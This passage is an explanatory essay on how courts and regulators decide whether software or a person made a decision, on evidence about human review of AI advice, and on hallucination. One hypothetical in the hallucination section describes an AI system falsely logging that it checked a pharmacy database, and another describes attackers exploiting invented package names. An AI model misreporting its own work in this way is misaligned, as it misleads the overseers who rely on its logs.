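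Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted this because officials now depend so much on automated systems. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" and has to allow for decisions made without human mental input. He thought a court should look at whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would see the outward act as a decision. A dog catcher who sent out a tax demand would not have made a decision, since the recipient could safely ignore it. But the official in this case was doing his job. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it, missing the typist's mistake. That person could not later claim that the letter did not count.

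Kerr's test is better for anyone who receives an official letter, because they cannot inspect the sender's thoughts. It also fits the Canadian tribunal's refusal to let Air Canada disown its chatbot. But the majority's ruling is narrower than it may sound. They treated the requirement of a mental process as a general statement that may not fit every issue. They also distinguished an earlier case in which two organisations wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council in that case had decided to refuse one organisation when it granted the other a permit, even if nobody had considered the refusal.

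Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal because it thought the appeal had too little prospect of success. The Australian parliament has mostly dealt with the problem one statute at a time. Under the law on registering business names, for example, a computer program can make a decision that legally counts as the agency's. Such a provision avoids the need for a mental process by declaring that the agency has decided, even if no one there has thought about the case.

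After the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated scheme demanded unlawful debts from welfare recipients, the government consulted in 2024 on general rules for automated decisions. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act that year. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something closely connected with making them. These disclosures will help people find out about automation, but the amendment does not change what counts as a decision to cancel a tax charge.

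### Effect on the outcome

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, but each exception requires safeguards. If a company relies on a contract or consent, for example, the person must at least be able to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

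In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for companies to use the word "solely" as a loophole. A bank, for example, could try to do so by putting an employee between the software and the customer and calling the software's output a recommendation.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the case only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. A German court then asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

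In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define a decision, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the judges thought the concept broad enough to include a calculated score. The credit agency SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling, which met the condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

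Under the ruling, the decision can be the score itself, which comes before the bank's refusal. If the refusal were the only decision, an employee's signature might be enough to take it outside Article 22, but nothing the employee does after the score is produced changes whether Article 22 applies to the score.

The judges had a practical reason for treating the score as a decision. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score. The bank might have to, but it could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The ruling places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which does know. It did not make credit scoring illegal, since one of the exceptions may apply, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

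A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German constitutional law site, found it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted how much the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. Suppose two banks buy the same score for the same woman. One refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while the other refuses only 55%, because its staff also look at savings and job history. Since the ruling relies on what lenders do, calculating her score is a decision if she applies to the first bank and probably not if she applies to the second, even though the agency's software did the same thing. The CJEU did not say what refusal rate makes a score a decision.

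The ruling is therefore easier to defend as a way of finding someone who can explain the refusal than as a definition of a decision. It also does not require the software to be an agent. Kenton and colleagues would not count a fixed scoring formula as an agent, but it can still produce a decision under EU law.

In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what the duty to explain requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that customers can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

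In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, and would let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text moves away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

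National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen. In February the Council's presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to omit the change to the structure of Article 22. By the summer the talks had stalled, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that the presidency's text was no longer on the agenda of a meeting meant to approve it.

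The governments agreed a common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the position's changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. This fits EDRi's account of the earlier draft but does not prove that the rewrite has been abandoned. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after its members settle their own position. Until the two sides agree on a change, Article 22 keeps its present wording and the CJEU's reading of it still applies. Even the Commission's version would mainly make the exceptions easier to use, and because it would keep the word "decision", it would not obviously undo the SCHUFA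 ruling.

### What the person contributes

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This part of the act took effect in February 2026. To judge whether the involvement was meaningful, a company must consider, among other things, the extent to which it reached the decision by profiling the person.

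The act also relaxes the rule for most automated decisions. A British company can generally make them if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. But Parliament did not specify what counts as "meaningful" human involvement, so a bank cannot tell from the act whether having an employee look at a file for thirty seconds would be enough.

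California's regulators were more specific. Their rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement has its own definition. The person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
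- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A business whose reviewer fails any of these conditions is using automated decision-making technology. If it does so for a "significant decision", it must tell people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a person. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

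These conditions are close to what anyone needs in order to answer for a machine's selection. They are also easier for an inspector to check than the British wording. An earlier draft went further and would have covered software that substantially *helped* a person decide, for example by producing a score that she used as a key factor. The regulators dropped that part, so a business can now avoid the rules by employing a reviewer who meets the three conditions, however often she agrees with the software. (How often reviewers do agree, and whether they should, is the subject of the next section.)

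Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was written to cover systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in making one. An output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the result. Careful human review does not exempt a system that meets this test. The act's duties would apply to a system that scores loan applications if the score could have led a loan officer to refuse a loan, even if she spent an hour studying the file.

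The legislature postponed the start of the act from February to 30 June 2026. In 2026 the state moved to replace it with a narrower law, planned for January 2027, that would apply when a system's output materially influences a decision. This wording makes it easier than the 2024 wording did to argue that a minor output does not count, but human review alone would still not exempt a case.

Colorado's 2024 act is the best-known source of the phrase "consequential decision". It defines one as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. California's list of significant decisions is shorter and leaves out insurance and legal services. The EU and Britain have no list, so a court has to consider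 how much a decision matters to the person. A refusal to insure someone's home is therefore consequential under Colorado's definition, not significant under California's, and open to argument in Europe. An open standard can cover harms that nobody thought to list, but a list makes it easier for a business to know in advance which decisions are covered.

American military policy sets a vaguer standard. A Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander who sets the conditions of an attack in advance may satisfy it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it said current models were not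 reliable enough to run. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked these measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute was partly over whether a supplier or the government should set the limit. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that a person who has only seconds to approve a strike may not have much control over it, which blurs the line between autonomous weapons and weapons under human control.

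### The type of output

The first definition in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, describes an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Under this wording, which comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, software can produce a decision with no person or mind involved.

The act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use rather than by which of these outputs they generate. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits and evaluating creditworthiness. The act therefore treats a credit score that only predicts default the same way as a program that refuses the loan.

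An exemption also depends on the difference between deciding and assisting. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It may qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, or if it only tidies up work a person has already finished. For example, software that corrects the grammar in a loan officer's report could be exempt. But a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, so a company that scores borrowers cannot claim the exemption by describing the score as advice.

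Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it would have revealed an error. For software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

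The act uses "decision" in two senses. Under its opening definition, software can output a decision. But the article on explanations, which lets someone harmed by a decision ask for an explanation of the AI system's part in it, concerns a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output". The deployer is the organisation using the system, such as a bank or an employer. It is sensible to attribute decisions that affect people's lives to the deployer, because software cannot answer a complaint.

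Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026. This delayed the duties for systems on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

### Mental terms in official definitions

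Officials have described AI agents in much more human terms. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven official, academic and industry frameworks relevant to such systems. They found that a report for the European Commission described AI agents as making "judgment calls". The government of New South Wales described agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". New Zealand's guidance for businesses described them as having agency, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that they might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data".

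Osmond and Jego object that a language model only predicts tokens. They argue that regulators who think it weighs trade-offs will try to govern a judgement that does not exist. In their view, regulators should instead govern what engineers choose, such as which databases an agent can open, which commands it can send and whether a person has to confirm them. They would say that if an agent misuses personal data, the developer gave it access it should not have had.

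The practical advice is good because a regulator can check whether a refill agent has permission to send prescriptions, but would struggle to check whether it exercises judgement. Osmond and Jego also point out a factual mistake in the New South Wales guidance, which describes agents as learning continuously. Usually, the software around a fixed model just stores notes for the model to read next time.

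Osmond and Jego's philosophical argument is weaker, because on the functional view predicting tokens does not rule out deciding. They find mental terms hard to avoid as well. The definition they recommend to lawmakers describes an agent as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

Osmond and Jego are also inconsistent about how far engineers control an agent. They write that its developer's written instructions strictly limit what it does, but when two other researchers propose making an agent check its own plans against a treaty, they reply that such instructions make a refusal more likely but cannot guarantee one. They are right, and the same is true of a developer's instructions. Permissions can stop an agent from opening a database, but nobody has settled beforehand exactly what it will do within those permissions. Lawmakers need a word for what the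 agent does there, and "selection" would work.

### One loan refusal under each test

Suppose Maria asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. A credit agency's model, trained on records of past loans, gives her a score of 38 out of 100, and the bank advises its clerks to refuse anyone below 50. A clerk sees the score, decides to refuse the loan and signs the letter. The clerk has the authority to lend anyway but looks at nothing else in the file. The bank's clerks refuse 97% of applicants with scores this low.

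These laws come from different places, and not all of them would reach this bank. *Pintarich* was about a public official's powers, for instance, and a federal privacy law takes much of what American banks know about their customers outside California's rules. But if each test did apply, the answers would be:

| Test | What was the decision, and whose was it? | What Maria could ask for |
|---|---|---|
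| Mental process (the majority in *Pintarich*) | The refusal. It was the clerk's, because she reached a conclusion and signed it | Whatever she could ask for after any human refusal |
| Effect on the outcome (the SCHUFA ruling) | The score. It was the credit agency's, because the bank draws strongly on it | An explanation from the agency, which also needs one of the exceptions to make the score lawful |
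| Human involvement (Britain and California) | The refusal. It was the bank's and probably automated, because the clerk added nothing to the score | Information about the automated decision and, in most cases, a person to reconsider it |
| Substantial factor (Colorado's 2024 wording) | The refusal. It was the bank's, and the score could have altered it | The main reasons, a chance to correct her data and an appeal |
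| Type of output (the EU's AI Act) | The refusal. It was the bank's, on the basis of a prediction from a high-risk system | From the bank, an explanation of the part the score played, once the duties apply |

Depending on the test, the clerk made the decision, the credit agency made it before she opened the file, or the bank made it automatically while she sat there. All three answers are consistent with the facts. They differ because each test identifies a decision for a different purpose. The Australian judges needed to know whether an official had used up a power, while the European judges wanted to find the company that could explain a credit score.

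If the bank's software sent the letter without a clerk, the refusal would clearly be automated under the British and Californian tests. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, there would be no decision at all unless a statute treated the refusal as one. Without such a statute, Maria would have the least to appeal against when nobody had considered her application.

Now suppose the bank keeps the clerk and gives her ten minutes for each file. She reads Maria's payslips, understands what the score means, considers the case and still refuses. In Britain and California, this is now probably a human decision, so the rules on automated decisions no longer apply, although Maria gets the same letter. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score would still count as a decision as long as the bank's clerks kept refusing nearly everyone with a low score. The bank can therefore avoid the British and Californian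 rules by giving the clerk time for this review, even if it never changes a refusal.

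## Who decides when a person signs off on an AI recommendation

The clerk's review could satisfy the law without affecting what happens to any applicant. When a company says that its AI only assists, it implies that the outcome depends on a person, and that claim can be tested.

### The override rate and a better comparison

The usual measure of who decides is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers change. A low rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers change 2% of recommendations, the system may be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers may catch every error, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and the reviewers may approve nearly everything.

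It is more informative to give the same files to people who do not see the recommendation. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 300 loan applications. Clerks who see the recommendation turn 6 of these refusals into approvals, an override rate of 2%. Equally qualified clerks who see only the files approve 60. If the 6 are among the 60, the cases divide as follows:

| Applications | Clerks who see the recommendation | Clerks who do not | What made the difference |
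|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approve | Approve | The clerk, who overruled the software |
| 54 | Refuse | Approve | The recommendation |
| 240 | Refuse | Refuse | Neither, since both routes lead to refusal |

The recommendation therefore determined the outcome in about 54 cases. This assumes that the 6 are all among the 60, which would not be true of real groups of clerks. If none of them were, the outcomes would differ in 66 cases. Unaided clerks would also disagree with one another on some files, so the software may not account for every difference.

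The 54 refusals may still have been correct, if most of those borrowers would have defaulted. The clerks may also have thought hard about the recommendations and found them persuasive. To test whether clerks are persuaded or simply deferring to the software, the bank could slip 20 refusals that it knows to be wrong into the queue and count how many a clerk catches. A clerk who catches 17 is checking the files, even if she rarely changes a real recommendation.

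Utah's figures for Doctronic show how often physicians agreed with the system, but not what they would have decided on the same requests without seeing its recommendation.

### Judges who override bail algorithms

In the United States, a judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, and some add a recommendation. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The underlying risk predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, so the recommendations themselves affected what judges did.

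It is harder to establish whether judges improve on such advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was far older in design than a language model and simply added up points for things like age, criminal record and pending charges. The judges did not automatically approve its recommendations. They overrode 18% overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

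Judges who release more people will see more of them miss court or commit new offences, so the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The economists used those judges' cases to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

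When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

Nobody could have identified the better judges from their override rates, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

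The study measures success by missed court dates and new arrests because preventing them is the only aim the law there allows bail judges. Someone who thinks judges should also consider a defendant's children would want a different measure. On any measure, the judges were making decisions, since their rulings sent people home or to jail, though most of them decided badly.

### When people improve on the AI, and when they make it worse

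Experiments in settings other than bail show when a person's final say helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the person made the final choice in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. The pooled results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

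People working with AI did 0.64 better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second gap was 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which covers most approvals and refusals.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, with an effect size of -0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

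If that is right, human review improves accuracy most where the AI is weaker than the reviewer. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will be in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews, and their corrections will reduce accuracy overall.

Most of the AI in those experiments predates modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The averages could be off, but the pattern matches the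 one that people found by hand two years earlier.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check a finished answer, though the pooled data cannot show that the division caused the better results.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

One reason for the losses is automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a system's output, which overseers are meant to watch for under the EU's AI Act. It can lead a doctor to stop a useful drug because the software wrongly warns of an interaction, or to miss a real interaction because the software gave no warning. The second kind of error is the greater danger when a person reviews approvals, because nothing on the screen shows where to look.

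Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, describe a related habit they call "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts an AI's answer without working out their own. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting one on others.

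In the first experiment, people working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% overstates how much thinking people gave up, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. A fairer estimate comes from comparison with the group that had no chatbot, which shows that wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the puzzles. But people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of them. If the advice had an effect only on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy on them by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

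The third experiment gave some participants a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Most people who review loans or prescriptions get no such feedback, or get it months later. But they are professionals with more at stake than a few cents, and they rarely work with a system that is wrong half the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that feedback matters than of how often a doctor would defer to an AI.

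### AI advice in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who have three years' training and an internship, type their notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, and the tool comments as they go. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks optional reading. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still reject the advice.

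*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly, at 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which supplied the model, wrote the study.

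Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients' health in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool improved the clinicians' notes and recorded treatment plans. If it also helped patients recover, the benefit was probably small.

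Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' choices about whether to follow it were unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of these choices must have been failures to follow good advice, the opposite of automation bias.

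Reviewers can also reject much of an AI system's advice without being good at telling which advice to follow. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient, read comments from a language model and revise the plan if they wished. A physician then examined the same patient and graded both plans without knowing which was which. The workers followed only about a third of the recommendations, but were barely better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The physicians found little or no improvement in the revised plans.

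Academic doctors who read only the written notes preferred the plans revised with AI. This is a reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, which physicians also judged from records, and about the reviews in Utah, where doctors rely largely on what the AI has recorded.

Even the newest of these studies used older models. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), as did Shaw and Nave. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and the Nigerian study took place in early 2025. Current models may give better advice, but nothing suggests that reviewers have become better at telling good advice from bad.

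### What the reviewer sees

Software can decide a case before a reviewer considers it. Suppose a program ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20. She rejects half of them, which is a high override rate, but the ranking has already eliminated the other 380 applicants, whose names she never saw.

Defaults have a similar effect. In the bail data, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation switched from release to detention. Accepting a recommendation is also often easier than changing it, particularly if a change means opening a file and writing a justification.

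Cigna, an American health insurer, is an extreme example. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system, called PXDX, would not count as AI in the modern sense. A computer checked claims against a list of the tests Cigna would pay for with each diagnosis and flagged those that did not match, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

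One of the claims Cigna denied was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had taken for vitamin D deficiency. The test showed he was deficient, but Cigna ruled the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of these denials. Across American insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials issued in 2021, according to PBS News Hour. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans won about 80% of their appeals against refusals to authorise treatment in advance. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. But a company that measures its error rate by successful appeals will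 miss the mistakes that nobody contests.

### The moral crumple zone

A Cigna medical director signed the letter to van Terheyden, which gave him the name of a person to blame if he wanted one. She had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what went wrong. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish argued that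 automation had contributed to the crash by leaving the pilots with only the rare and difficult moments, and that blaming them hid how much it had contributed.

A reviewer in the same position has good reason to agree with the software, because she can point to the recommendation if it proves wrong but is solely responsible for a mistaken override. Albright's results fit this explanation. Judges may have become more lenient because the recommendation meant that a mistake would do them less harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while rates of misconduct hardly changed.

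An AI recommendation can protect the reviewer who signs off on it or expose her to blame, probably depending on her standing. A judge can cite the algorithm in her defence, whereas a clerk on a short contract may have her signature cited against her by her employer. Holding reviewers more strictly to account will not necessarily make them check more carefully, and it may make them defer more to the recommendation.

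### Do oversight rules legitimise systems that people cannot correct?

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that requiring human review can make things worse. His reasoning runs:

1. Governments recognise that an algorithm may be too unreliable or unfair to act alone.
2. They allow its use anyway, on condition that a person oversees it.
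3. People generally cannot provide the oversight that these rules expect of them.
4. So the rules make a faulty algorithm acceptable without correcting its faults.

A welfare office might have to abandon software that wrongly stops one payment in ten. If an official reviews the software's decisions, critics may accept it, even if she catches only a few of the errors. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both would be subject to public scrutiny before the system goes into use.

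Defenders of human review usually reply that its failures under poor conditions don't show that it fails under good ones, and that people can correct a system if they have enough time, independent information and the authority to change the outcome. Some evidence supports this. The best bail judges used facts that the algorithm lacked, and the people identifying birds added 17 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. But a doctor who has only 1.2 seconds can't be expected to do the same.

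But those conditions do not guarantee success. The Nigerian health workers had the patient in front of them and were free to reject any advice, yet they chose among the recommendations little better than chance. The bail judges had full authority, and most of them made the results worse. Reviewers also need to be good at the task and to find out when they were wrong. This supports Green's demand for evidence, because a reviewer could meet a rule that requires only time and authority and still catch no errors. The evidence does not support a general ban on human review, since some reviewers clearly help.

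### When the person decided in fact

A reviewer has actually made the decision when the outcome depended on her own assessment of the case. She must have had information that could have shown the recommendation to be wrong, considered it, and been able to act on what she found. She doesn't need to have disagreed with the recommendation. One Penda clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public about a child whose condition she would have missed without AI Consult. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. The tool changed the outcome, but Njeri had the child in front of her, reconsidered and chose to act, so it would be odd to say the software decided for her.

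Judging by the evidence ProPublica gathered, the Cigna doctors decided only in form. They clicked deliberately, and they could presumably have refused to sign a batch. But nothing in van Terheyden's file could have affected the result, because nobody opened it.

Most review falls somewhere between these two, and who decides can vary from one file to the next. The bank's clerks decided the 6 cases in which they overruled the software. In each of the other 294, the clerk also decided if they read the payslips and agreed with the refusal, but not if they only looked at the score and signed. The same clerk may read the payslips on Monday morning and check only the score late on Friday. When a company says that a human makes the final decision, it is describing its procedure. Only testing reviewers with planted errors, or comparing them with reviewers who work without the software, can show how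 often the statement is true.

Utah could run the same checks before Doctronic leaves Phase One. In Phase Two, physicians will see each renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy. If they catch most of the planted errors, that change will remove a real safeguard. If they catch hardly any, the software has already been deciding the outcome, and the change will make little difference to which renewals go through.

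## What hallucination is, why it happens and how often

A *hallucination* is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Reviewers can miss hallucinations because they may look right. Critics of delegation argue that a system that hallucinates should never act without review. Defenders reply that hallucinations are becoming less frequent and that other software can catch many of the rest.

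### Four kinds of hallucination

The word covers several faults that need different checks. Suppose an AI system is handling a refill request for a blood pressure drug. It could produce:

- *a false statement about the world*, such as that the drug is safe in pregnancy when it is not
- *a statement that a supplied document does not support*, such as a normal potassium result in its summary of a record that contains no potassium test
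- *an invented source*, such as a treatment guideline that nobody wrote
- *a false report of its own work*, such as a note that it checked the pharmacy database when the search had failed

When the system acts without review, unsupported statements about the patient and false reports matter most. The drug's risk in pregnancy is the same for everyone, so a pharmacist can write a fixed rule that blocks the renewal regardless of the model's output. But a rule that checks whether the patient's potassium is normal will accept an invented normal result. A false report does further damage because it enters the log. A physician who reviews a random sample of renewals, as in Utah's Phase Three, may read that the system checked for allergies and not check again.

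Invented sources do less harm here, since a refill service can send an order without citing anything. Invented names are more dangerous in programming, where an AI agent may try to install a software package whose name the model made up. If an attacker has published malicious code under that name, the agent can install it on the user's computer.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. False statements in the training data cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true.

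Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false:

1. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors.
2. Any language model can sort them, because it gives each one a probability. Count a statement as true if its probability is above a certain threshold, and as false otherwise.
3. A model that sorts badly gives too much probability to errors or too little to true statements, which leaves more probability for errors.
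4. The model writes statements in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that sorts badly also writes errors.

More exactly, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible errors. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make it small. If δ is close to zero, a model that sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly will write false ones at least 19.5% of the time.

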